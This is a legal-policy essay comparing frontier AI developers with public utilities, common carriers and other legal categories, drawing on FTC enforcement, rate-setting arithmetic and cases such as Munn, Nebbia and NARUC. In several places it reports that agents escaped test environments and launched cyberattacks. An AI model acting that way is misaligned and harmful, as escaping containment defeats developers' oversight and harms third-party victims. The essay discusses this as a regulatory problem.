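# Which Legal Category Should Frontier AI Developers Fall Into?

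## What a legal category decides

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known examples as of December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A legal category, such as "bank", "airline" or "medical device", is a class of firm, service or product to which the law attaches a set of duties and protections. Frontier developers have no settled category. Lawyers and legislators have compared them to public utilities, which provide an essential service and whose prices, quality and market entry a regulator controls; to common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms; and to platforms, which store, rank or pass on content supplied by others. They have also been compared to publishers, which issue content as their own, to defence contractors, and to systemically important institutions, whose failure would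 damage the wider financial system or economy. A few US states have written a new category for frontier developers alone.

The technology has no settled name. Industry and government mostly agree that the law should recognise a distinct class of the most advanced systems, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. However, a US executive order, since revoked, called them "dual-use foundation models", the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and researchers and the companies themselves prefer "frontier models". These terms overlap but are not synonyms. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from a model, whereas bank supervisors use the phrase to mean financial contagion.

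### Why the label matters

A company's legal category can determine whether a regulator has authority over it. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, sued AT&T Mobility for slowing down customers' data whether or not the network was congested. The FTC called this unfair and deceptive. AT&T asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding that question, arguing that it was a common carrier and that Congress had exempted common carriers from the FTC's authority.

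In 2016 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with AT&T. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC* recounts that both the FTC and the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), thought this ruling opened a potential gap in which neither agency could police many actions by telecommunications companies. A larger panel of the same court reversed that decision in 2018. The 2016 reading of the word "carrier" could have left a large company without a supervisor for much of what it did, and nobody had yet ruled on whether the slowdowns were lawful.

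Four questions bring out what any category does.

1. Who is in it? The answer depends on a trigger, the fact that places a firm in the category. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses several for AI developers, among them the cost of the computing power behind a model, the model's score on tests such as finding software vulnerabilities, and its number of commercial users. A cost trigger picks out rich companies. A test score could pick out a small one.
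2. What must it do, and what does it get in return? Some categories bring protections, such as immunity from certain lawsuits, and companies may seek a label for that reason. AT&T did.
3. Who supervises it? The supervisor may be a specialist regulator with staff who inspect the firm regularly, a general agency that acts on suspicion, or nobody except the courts.
4. What follows a breach? Consequences run from a private claim for damages to fines, orders to change a product, or loss of the right to operate.

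### Four lines of business

These questions are hard to answer for a frontier developer partly because it runs four businesses. It trains models, sells other businesses access to them, runs an assistant for consumers, and sells to governments.

Harm can occur during training, before a model has any customers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed cases of agents that broke out of a test environment and launched cyberattacks. A category that applies only once there is a sale or a user would not cover a model still being tested. This is a reason to consider the newer labels based on computing power or the model's danger, and to compare developers with institutions whose internal failures affect everyone else.

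Business customers send requests to the developer's servers and build the answers into their own products. An investor page, InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, says Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, over 1,000 of which spend more than a million dollars a year. A developer that so many businesses depend on might be classed as a public utility or common carrier. A common carrier has much less freedom to turn customers away than a developer has under its usage policy (its own rules on what customers may do with its models).

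The consumer assistant brings the company into direct contact with the public. The company could plausibly be called a platform, because the user supplies the question, a publisher, because its model composes the reply, or the maker of a product that may be defective. Consumer assistants also matter more to some companies than to others. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, judged in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Anthropic's Claude had a solid base of business users but was not competitive as a consumer platform. A label designed around consumer chatbots would fit such a company only loosely.

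AI developers that sell to governments may be called defence contractors, at least when the buyer is the military. These sales also make the state both a customer and a regulator. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that the US government's actions and attitudes towards the company could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation.

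### Rules for firms, products and activities

Legislators who want to regulate a frontier developer must also choose whether a rule applies to the firm, its products, or its activities. A rule for firms covers the whole company. A bank supervisor, for example, examines the bank's management and reserves as well as its individual loans. A product rule covers the thing sold, as with the approval of a medical device. An activity rule applies only while a company is doing a particular thing.

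Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier statutes should be built around large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Much of the case against regulating by model is technical. Pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of building a model, uses computing resources that regulators can track, and the size of a run roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. But Caputo (2025) pointed to growing evidence that progress no longer depended on ever-larger pretraining, which undermines rules that assume it does. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, thresholds drafted before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would have missed those models even though they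 were plainly at the frontier. If developers come to update a model continuously, it may also become unclear where one model ends and the next begins, while the company remains identifiable.

Rules for firms are weaker at addressing risks that arise when other people use the model. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document training and testing and to inform the businesses that adapt the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a developer can record known biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank's use of the model will differ between Frankfurt and London. The same paper notes that harm from online content often arises in the service around a model, where a company ranks, recommends and moderates what the model produces. Rules for activities address that kind of harm better. Rules for firms can also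 miss a small company with a dangerous model if the category includes only large companies.

Neither side is right about all four lines of business. Escapes from a test environment happen inside the company before a product is on sale, so a rule that applies to the firm is well suited to covering them. A misleading chatbot is a problem with what the company offers and to whom, so a rule for the product or activity may be enough, without any need to assess the company's size.

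### Who does the classifying

A firm can enter a category by three routes. In the simplest, the legislature writes a threshold into the law, and a company can compare its own revenue or computing power with it. Companies can then be certain whether they are covered, but the threshold becomes outdated. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts two responses to this problem. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the thresholds itself as algorithms and hardware improve, while SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires only an annual reassessment.

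Designation is a decision by an authority that a named firm or service belongs to a category. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training fell below the computing threshold. This lets officials respond to facts the legislature did not foresee, but it makes the law less predictable for companies.

Court rulings come last, usually after something has gone wrong, when a judge decides whether old legal terms cover a new business. The AT&T case involved all three routes. Congress had written the exemption for common carriers into the FTC Act, and the FCC had reclassified mobile data service by order. In *FTC v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2018), the Ninth Circuit then held that the exemption protects a company only to the extent that it is providing common carrier services, and that the FCC's order did not remove the FTC's authority over conduct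 before the order. A classification therefore has a starting date as well as a scope. Courts can also review an agency's classification, and they have done so for several earlier technologies.

The judges relied on earlier decisions under which a business can be a common carrier for some purposes and not for others, as the law firm Cooley explained in *Ninth Circuit Rescues FTC Authority Over Common Carriers' Non-Carrier Services* (2018). By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could in principle be a carrier when it sells access to businesses, a publisher when its assistant answers a consumer, and a contractor when it supplies an army.

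Companies already hold several labels. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists three on its opening pages, none of which depends on what Anthropic's models can do. The first is Delaware public benefit corporation, a label Anthropic chose for itself. Such a corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. The second is industry code 7372, for prepackaged software. The third is "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, because an entity of Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote.

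### The default in the United States

Where no special category applies, US law treats a frontier developer as an ordinary company. Contract law governs its dealings with customers, tort law allows people it has injured to sue, and consumer protection law limits what it may do and claim in the market. These laws are no longer the only constraints. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, says that three states have enacted frontier safety statutes and that the federal government regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. A power to block releases on unspecified criteria is hard to place in any legal category, because a company cannot tell how to meet them.

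The consumer protection part of the default answers all four questions. The FTC (2025) describes its powers in a memo. The agency may investigate nearly any business in or affecting commerce, except banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers. The central duty comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or other conduct likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

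A first breach has milder consequences than many people would expect. The FTC can bring a case before an administrative law judge and, if it succeeds, order the company to stop. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction. Civil penalties under Section 5 generally require that the company violated an earlier order against it, knowingly violated a formal FTC rule, or had actual knowledge that the FTC had already condemned the practice in a litigated case against someone else. New technologies tend to produce new practices, and there may be no rule or earlier case that covers them.

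The FTC is now using these powers on AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the agency opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency confirmed the subject was potential consumer protection violations. The press calls these demands subpoenas, but they are legally civil investigative demands, which unlike subpoenas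 can require written answers as well as documents and testimony. A company may petition the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand, and the FTC may ask a federal court to enforce it.

On October 26, the FTC went on to demand testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, which it did not name (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. State officials have similar tools. On the day of the FTC's first demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

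These general powers fit deception cases better than security incidents. In a deception case, the FTC compares what a company promised, usually in its marketing materials and privacy policies, with what it did. If an agent escapes a test and breaks into a stranger's website, the victim may never have been the developer's customer or read its promises, and the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers. Section 5 also contains no general duty to test a model before release or to report an incident afterwards. The administration announced a reporting duty separately in October, when the Super Intelligence Force, a presidential body that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and remedy them.

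## Public utilities: regulated prices, service and entry

Electricity and water companies are the usual examples of public utilities. In *AI as a Public Utility*, the law professor Sitaraman (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as seeing "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". American utility law is older than the electricity industry, and its founding case was about grain.

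### From grain to milk

In the 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way to the Atlantic coast. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen grain warehouses, and every January they published storage prices they had agreed among themselves. An Illinois law of 1871 required operators of such warehouses to get a licence from a court, post a $10,000 bond, and publish a price for the year that applied to every customer. The law capped that price at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn & Scott ran a warehouse called the Northwestern Elevator without a licence and charged more than the cap. A Chicago court fined them $100.

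Munn & Scott argued that the cap deprived them of property without due process of law. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by a vote of 7–2 according to a case summary from Oxford University Press. Chief Justice Waite relied on an old English rule that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. He applied it to the warehouses because they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed. Waite conceded that the business was recent and fast-growing and that no earlier statute was quite like this one, but he didn't think this made the law invalid. The Court also applied the law to Munn & Scott even though they had built their warehouse nine years before it. AI developers could likewise argue that their industry is new and that they invested before the law, and *Munn* is a precedent against both arguments.

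Justice Field, who dissented, thought the principle undermined private property rights, and courts spent decades arguing over its scope. In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court followed *Munn* and upheld New York's cap of five-eighths of a cent a bushel for elevating grain. In 1932 it struck down an Oklahoma law that required a permit to make and sell ice. According to vLex's *Nebbia v. New York*, the Court said the ice business was as essentially private as a grocer's or a dairyman's.

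The dairyman lost that status within two years. Milk prices had fallen below the cost of production, and in 1933 a New York board fixed the price in shops at nine cents a quart. A Rochester grocer named Nebbia was convicted of selling two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, the price of the milk alone. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fixed price, even though it accepted that dairying was not a public utility and that nobody had a monopoly of it. The majority rejected the idea that only a "closed class or category" of businesses is open to such regulation, and held that price control is unconstitutional only if it is arbitrary, discriminatory or demonstrably irrelevant to a policy the legislature is free to adopt.

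An American legislature does not have to prove that a frontier developer resembles a grain warehouse before it regulates the developer's prices. Later rulings still let owners challenge a price so low that it confiscates their investment. Otherwise, whether to regulate developers as utilities is a policy choice that depends on whether controls on prices, service and entry would work.

### Which businesses qualify

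Legislatures have designated industries as public utilities one at a time, without setting a numerical threshold that makes a company one. Sitaraman compares the test to a family resemblance and gives three common features.

- A utility is usually an input to other activities, as electricity is to a factory.
- It usually provides a service rather than a good. A customer cannot store or resell the service, so the provider keeps some power over whoever depends on it.
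- Something limits competition. One or a few firms may be able to meet the whole demand most cheaply, the service may gain value as more people use it, or customers may find it costly to switch. In some industries, such as the post, providers also have to connect with each other.

Selling model access to businesses fits the first two features well. The customer builds the model's answers into its own product, and the developer can cut off access. A model that anyone can download and run is closer to a good, because users can keep a copy whatever the developer does later. Competition is harder to judge. Training is expensive, which favours a small number of firms, but a customer gains little when others use the same model, unless the developer uses their data to improve it. Consumer assistants fit less well, because for many users they are the end product. Training has no customers, so it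 is not a service.

### Setting the price

American regulators traditionally start from a utility's costs. American Affairs describes the method as one big division problem, with total cost on top and the volume of service underneath. The regulator first works out how much revenue the company needs:

R = O + B × r

R is the required revenue, and O is operating cost, including each year's depreciation and taxes, which Jamison's *Rate of Return* lists separately. B, the rate base, is what the company paid for its assets minus the depreciation so far. The allowed return, r, is the percentage that lenders and shareholders may earn on those assets. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Rate of Return* sets out essentially this sum, with some adjustments to B. *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, from NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, describes the return as "authorized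 (not guaranteed)", so a company that overspends or sells less than it forecast can earn less.

A hypothetical developer with operating costs of $20 billion, net assets of $60 billion and an allowed return of 9% would have a return of $5.4 billion and required revenue of $25.4 billion. If it expected to process 10^16 tokens (words or parts of words) in the year, the regulated price would be $2.54 per million tokens.

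Falling costs would create a problem by the second year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the developer's service followed that trend, work that cost $2.54 at the start of the year would cost about 70 cents after six months and 20 cents after twelve. A cap still set at $2.54 would no longer protect customers. But if the regulator cut the price to 20 cents and volume stayed the same, the developer would collect only about $2 billion. That would not cover the $5.4 billion return on its assets, let alone electricity and staff. To collect the original $25.4 billion, it would need to sell 13 times as many tokens.

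Depreciation adds to the difficulty. Suppose the $20 billion of operating cost includes $10 billion to write off the assets over six years. If the chips turn out to be useful for only three years, the annual write-off doubles and the price rises to $3.54, just as the market price is falling sharply. The regulator would also have to decide whether to treat a training run as an asset that earns a return or an expense that customers repay once.

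Epoch AI's figure is for the price of a fixed level of performance, but many customers move to a better model when one comes out, and the price of the best model may fall much more slowly. That would protect the developer's revenue, but the regulator would still have to set a price for each new model. Tokens from different models are not interchangeable the way kilowatt-hours are, and a better model may need fewer of them for the same task.

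Price caps, Britain's usual alternative, would have the same problem. When Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984, it let the company's average prices rise each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage, initially 3%, and the company kept any further savings. To match a 13-fold fall in a year, the percentage would have to be about 92%. A regulator who guessed 80% would leave the price 2.6 times too high after one year. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* says that traditional rate regulation works tolerably well when demand grows in small, predictable steps. That may roughly describe demand for data centre buildings and power connections, but it doesn't describe demand for access to models.

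### The other tools

Service obligations require a utility to keep providing its service to a set standard, often throughout a territory. They commonly include the duty to serve all comers, which common carriers also have. An AI developer under a service obligation might have to meet a minimum standard of reliability, or give long notice before withdrawing a model that other companies have built products on.

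Entry permits can be open or exclusive. The Illinois licence was open to any warehouse operator who met the conditions, and a court could revoke it. Many electricity companies hold an exclusive territory, which the state grants in exchange for price control and a duty to serve. Exclusivity avoids duplicate power lines but shuts out rivals. Legislators who propose to "license" frontier developers should say which kind of permit they mean.

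Separation of business lines prevents a utility from competing with its own customers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they held a stake. A railway that owned a coal mine had a reason to treat competing mines badly. Narechania and Sitaraman favour separation partly because it is easy to enforce, since the regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. Under a rule that only requires equal treatment, the regulator has to study the company's conduct or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

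Interconnection rules require rivals to link their systems. Telephone companies had to connect each other's calls and later had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a common programming interface that let an application built on one company's model send its requests to another's. Switching is also difficult in cloud computing, where customers rent computing power and storage in someone else's data centre. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that identified technical barriers as a main obstacle to switching cloud provider. In the EU, the Data Act already requires cloud providers to make switching easier.

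Public ownership can replace the regulated company or compete with it. About 30% of American electricity comes from publicly or mutually owned utilities, according to *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (Ellis, 2025). A government can also run a "public option" alongside private firms, which then have to compete with its prices. Japan was building a supercomputer for AI companies on this model when Narechania and Sitaraman wrote. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a third form, in which a sovereign wealth fund would hold half the shares of the leading AI companies (*Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?*, 2026). One supporter quoted there, Todd Tucker, cares less about the money than about democratic control of the technology. But shares bring control only if the government uses its votes, and the fund would profit from sales that other officials might want to restrict.

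### Chips, cloud, models and applications

"AI" is too broad a category to apply these tools to. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers and look for concentration in each. An application such as ChatGPT depends on a model, the model runs in a cloud provider's data centre, and the data centre needs chips.

| Layer | Who controls it | Tools they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few designers and manufacturers | Subsidies that help new entrants; equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
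| Cloud | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Separation from models and applications; equal access at published prices; easier switching; a public or cooperative cloud |
| Models | A small number of developers | Equal access for businesses that build on a model; a common interface; joint training on data that each company keeps; cooperatives run by users |
| Applications | Many companies that depend on the other layers | Mostly indirect: fairer terms from suppliers |

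The case for utility regulation is strongest for cloud computing. Ramzanali says in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that the three big providers hold roughly two-thirds of the market and are expanding into other layers, with exclusive agreements and preferential access to computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman would make them sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity, without favouring their own models. This rule would affect Google both as the owner of a large cloud business and as a developer of frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI would mainly benefit from it as customers.

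The rules for the model layer would apply to developers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises *AI Neutrality*, a January 2026 proposal by Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan, which calls for a fairness requirement for developers because many start-ups depend on a few companies' models. A developer that sells model access to a start-up and also offers a competing application has the same incentive to favour its own business as the railway with a coal mine.

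Narechania and Sitaraman reject the complaint that AI changes too quickly to regulate. They argue that the supply chain is fairly stable even while the products improve, and that delay gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. Their argument is convincing for separation and equal access, since a regulator can enforce both without knowing what a token costs to produce, but it doesn't support price control. Regulators would also have little recent experience to draw on, since even Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* concedes that nobody has successfully applied utility law to a new industry in decades.

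### What goes into a model

All these tools concern who can obtain a service and on what terms. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), the law professor Julie Cohen argues that some of the worst problems with AI lie elsewhere. She says utility regulation is good at securing access to infrastructure and its outputs but relatively insensitive to how the infrastructure is designed and where its inputs come from.

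Cohen is concerned about one input, the data used to train models. It comes from an internet that large platforms have organised to track people's behaviour and encourage particular kinds of content. She attributes two faults to this source. Models present invented information as fact, and they sometimes produce amoral or antisocial content. These faults are usually called hallucination and misalignment. Cohen rejects the first term because it implies that a model can see and understand, and the second because it makes a problem that starts with platforms' data collection look mainly technical. A cheap, reliable service that is open to everyone could still have both faults. She adds that energy and water regulators have run into similar limits when they faced new questions about system design and sources of supply.

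Narechania and Sitaraman partly anticipate Cohen. They suggest that if poor training data is the concern, regulating the companies that store and process data may do more good than regulating models. New York's regulation of milk is also a precedent for regulating inputs. The state had been passing health laws about milk since 1862, and by the time it fixed the price, farmers had to follow rules on feeding their cows, maintaining their barns and quarantining tubercular herds. However, those rules came from public health law, and the price board came later. Cohen is right that a legislature that adopts only the utility tools will leave the data largely unregulated.

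### Rivalry and over-investment

The simplest objection to utility status is that frontier developers compete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell similar services, and a business can buy from more than one of them. The cost of a given result has also fallen 13-fold a year, which does not look like a monopolist restricting supply to keep prices up, although technical progress could cut a monopolist's costs too.

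The objection fails in constitutional law. The court in *Nebbia* cited an earlier case that upheld North Dakota's control of grain storage prices, even though about six hundred elevators along one railway line competed keenly. The objection is stronger as policy, because a regulator who fixes prices in a competitive market may do worse than the market would. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that competition between models can hide dependence on a few cloud and chip companies. They also doubt that freely available models will solve the problem, since those models run on the same clouds and a large company can release one to strengthen its own position. Their argument supports rules for the cloud much more than a price cap on developers.

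Rate regulation can also encourage waste. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company has a reason to buy more equipment than it needs if its allowed return is higher than what it pays to raise capital. Suppose the invented developer can raise money at 7% and earn 9%. Another $10 billion of data centres would give its investors $200 million a year more than they require, whether or not the new buildings save any money. Customers would pay $900 million a year for the return, or 9 cents more per million tokens, plus depreciation.

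Later statistical studies of electricity companies disagreed about how strong this effect is. Regulators can refuse to count imprudent spending, or they can set the allowed return equal to the cost of capital, which is the remedy in Ellis's title. Both would be difficult with frontier developers. A commission would have to decide whether a huge data centre was prudent before anyone knew what the next models would need, and the developers have little financial history from which to estimate their cost of capital. Some utility scholars already fear over-investment in AI even without this incentive. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *After the AI Crash* (March 2026) describes how trillions of dollars of AI spending could end in an economy-wide crash, and proposes turning stranded data centres into a public cloud. If the regulator had approved the spending, rate regulation could move part of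 the loss from shareholders to customers.

### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The Civil Aeronautics Board is the standard American example. In 1938 Congress placed interstate airlines under a federal regulator that decided which routes each airline could fly and what fares it could charge. The regulator admitted no new major national airline for four decades. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and often charged about half as much for similar distances. In the early 1970s the Board let three large airlines agree to cut the number of flights on transcontinental routes.

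American Affairs quotes the economist Alfred Kahn on how far utility pricing departs from economic principles. Kahn became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977 and began to loosen its rules. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and closed the Board at the end of 1984. Fares fell in real terms over the following decades. But according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which supports utility regulation, the industry consolidated into an oligopoly that offers travellers limited options and poor service, and it still seeks public support after major crises.

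Both accounts can be true. The Board's record is strong evidence against exclusive entry permits and against regulators who protect established companies from lower prices, but much weaker evidence against separation or interconnection, which burden those companies. It is also debatable how much of the record was capture, because Congress had told the Board to promote the industry as well as police it.

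Companies have sometimes asked for regulation. Phenomenal World (2026) recounts that electricity magnate Samuel Insull argued in 1910 that the industry had to accept "the obligations of monopoly" to avoid being taken over by cities. Sitaraman notes that critics treat such benefits to business as proof of capture, but that some of the field's aims, such as building a reliable national system, were always meant to help businesses. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have made a request reminiscent of the old airline industry, asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. A joint slowdown might make AI safer, but it might also protect the companies from new competitors. Any regulator with the power to approve one would have to distinguish between these effects,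 relying largely on information from the companies.

### Catastrophic misuse

Some people advocate utility status for safety reasons. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* opens with OpenAI's 2025 statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Most utility tools would not reduce this risk, and some would increase it. A price cap would make a model cheaper for everyone, including someone who wants to make a pathogen. Universal service and equal access would bring in more users and limit a developer's freedom to refuse them. Interconnection would let a user refused by one developer switch easily to another.

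Price regulation could indirectly support safety testing. In *Nebbia* the investigators warned that farmers who could not earn a reasonable return might become less careful about contamination. Developers in a price war have a similar reason to spend less on safety testing. Under the cost formula, a regulated developer could recover that spending from its customers. In the invented case, an extra $1 billion of testing would add 10 cents per million tokens. Someone would still have to require the testing, and if the rule did not cover every developer, a rival could skip the tests and charge less.

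Narechania and Sitaraman propose a way to control users. Every application depends on a model and almost every model depends on a cloud, so a government could hold model and cloud suppliers liable for what their customers do, which would push them to screen customers. It could also require a licence for every user and allow access only to people with training. They acknowledge that the compliance work might raise barriers to new companies. The proposal is also in tension with their equal-access rules, so a statute that contained both would have to specify when a supplier may refuse a customer.

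Of the tools in utility law, an entry permit comes closest to a safety tool, because a regulator can attach conditions to it and withdraw it. The conditions could include tests before release and security for the model. To cover an agent that escapes during training, the permit would have to apply before the company had a service to sell. It would then be a licence for a dangerous activity and would retain little of utility law.

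## Common carriers: the duty to serve everyone

A common carrier must serve anyone who asks, on just and reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Railways, ferries and telephone companies are the usual examples. Many of them are also public utilities, but a carrier can be small, have many competitors and set its own prices, as long as they are reasonable. Frontier developers, by contrast, write their usage policies without input from users or outside partners, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), so they alone decide what people may do with their models.

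An American company can generally refuse to deal with anyone, unless a contract, antitrust law or civil rights law forbids the refusal. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for instance, bars companies from refusing a contract because of the customer's race. Britain's Equality Act forbids refusals on more grounds, and EU competition law occasionally requires a dominant company to supply a rival. Carrier status would reverse this default by requiring a developer to have an acceptable reason for turning any customer away.

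### From ferries to telephones

The first reported case on the duty, about a ferryman, dates to 1348, according to an Ohio appeals court judgment excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026). By the seventeenth century the duty also covered innkeepers and farriers. Carriers had to pay for goods they lost, almost as insurers would. Judge Wilkey (1976), in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, explained that the law was this strict because carriers had invited the whole public's business and their customers had no control over how safely they or their goods were carried.

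Congress applied the duty to railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Telegraph companies had accepted a version of it forty years earlier. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate subcommittee that the company Samuel Morse set up in 1846 promised to serve customers in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", except that government messages could go first in an emergency. New York wrote the rule into state law in 1848. Connecticut extended its telegraph statutes to telephones in 1879, three years after their invention, by adding the words "or telephone".

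Telegraph companies had less liability than railways. In *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894), a wool dealer lost more than $20,000 because the company garbled a coded telegram. The U.S. Supreme Court held that telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike but were not insurers, and it let Western Union limit its liability to the price of the message. Telegraph companies, which could not choose their messages, were also seldom liable for libel in them. Carriers of communications usually give up most of their choice over what they carry in return for having little liability for it.

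The main federal version of the duty is now in the Communications Act of 1934, which applies it to telephone companies. The FCC supervises them, and a customer who thinks a carrier has broken the rules can complain to the FCC or sue for damages in federal court. The services that the category covers can change, and the FCC has moved broadband in and out of it more than once.

### The NARUC test

The 1934 Act defines a common carrier circularly, as anyone "engaged as a common carrier for hire", so the courts had to supply a test. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. did so in 1976, in two cases that NARUC, the state regulators' association, brought against the FCC.

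In the first case, the FCC had created a new class of commercial operators to run mobile radio systems for paying clients. It classified them as private so that the price and service rules would not apply, and the court accepted this. Wilkey wrote that a common carrier must hold itself out to serve everyone indifferently. It may specialise, and it may turn away types of business it does not normally accept or business it has no capacity for. But a company that decides case by case whether to deal with a customer, and on what terms, is a private carrier. The test is the company's practice, whether or not any law obliges it to serve everyone.

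The second *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* concerned two-way links over cable television networks, which might let one computer exchange data with another or a citizen contact the city council. Wilkey added a second requirement, formulated by the FCC, that customers "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing", where "intelligence" means information. Most uses of the cable links met both requirements. The operators had to give access first come, first served, and the result didn't change because they also had to ban gambling and obscenity or could charge non-commercial users less. Wilkey also assessed each of a company's activities separately, as the Ninth Circuit later did in the AT&T Mobility case.

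### Applying the test to a developer

Developers commonly let a business sign up online for model access, on standard terms and at a published price per token. That looks like an offer to the public. A usage policy does not necessarily change this, since the cable operators also banned some uses. But large customers often negotiate their own prices and capacity, and developers sometimes decide whether to serve a particular customer.

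*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes one such decision. In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose access to some Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant. A carrier may turn customers away when it runs out of capacity, but Kaplan's explanation was about Windsurf's expected buyer.

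One decision of this kind probably wouldn't settle the status of a service with hundreds of thousands of customers, but a developer could make more of them by writing more individual contracts. *After NARUC I* (Jansen, 1989) described how communications companies could avoid heavy regulation in much the same way, by classifying their new services as private carriage. The NARUC test is a poor tool against arbitrary refusals because it gives the most freedom to the companies that are most selective about their customers.

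The second part of the test is a bigger obstacle. A customer writes the prompt, but the model composes the reply. Wilkey said it was enough if the customer "explicitly or implicitly" determined the return message, and one could argue that a prompt implicitly determines the answer. But in that case the customer sent the return message back up the cable, and the cable company composed nothing. Congress adopted a stricter definition in 1996, under which telecommunications means transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A language model is useful only because its reply differs from the prompt. The same law has a separate class, information services, for businesses that offer a capability for generating or transforming information, among other things. The carrier rules do not apply to that class, which describes a language model fairly well.

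Model access is somewhat closer to carriage than a consumer assistant is, because a business that adapts the model, supplies the documents and fixes the format of the output controls far more of the result than a person who types one question. But the developer's model generates the words in both cases. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had similarly treated Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, as Google's own content. Without a new statute, American courts are therefore unlikely to find that developers are common carriers. Legislatures could create the duty, and two states have tried something similar with social media.

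### Social media

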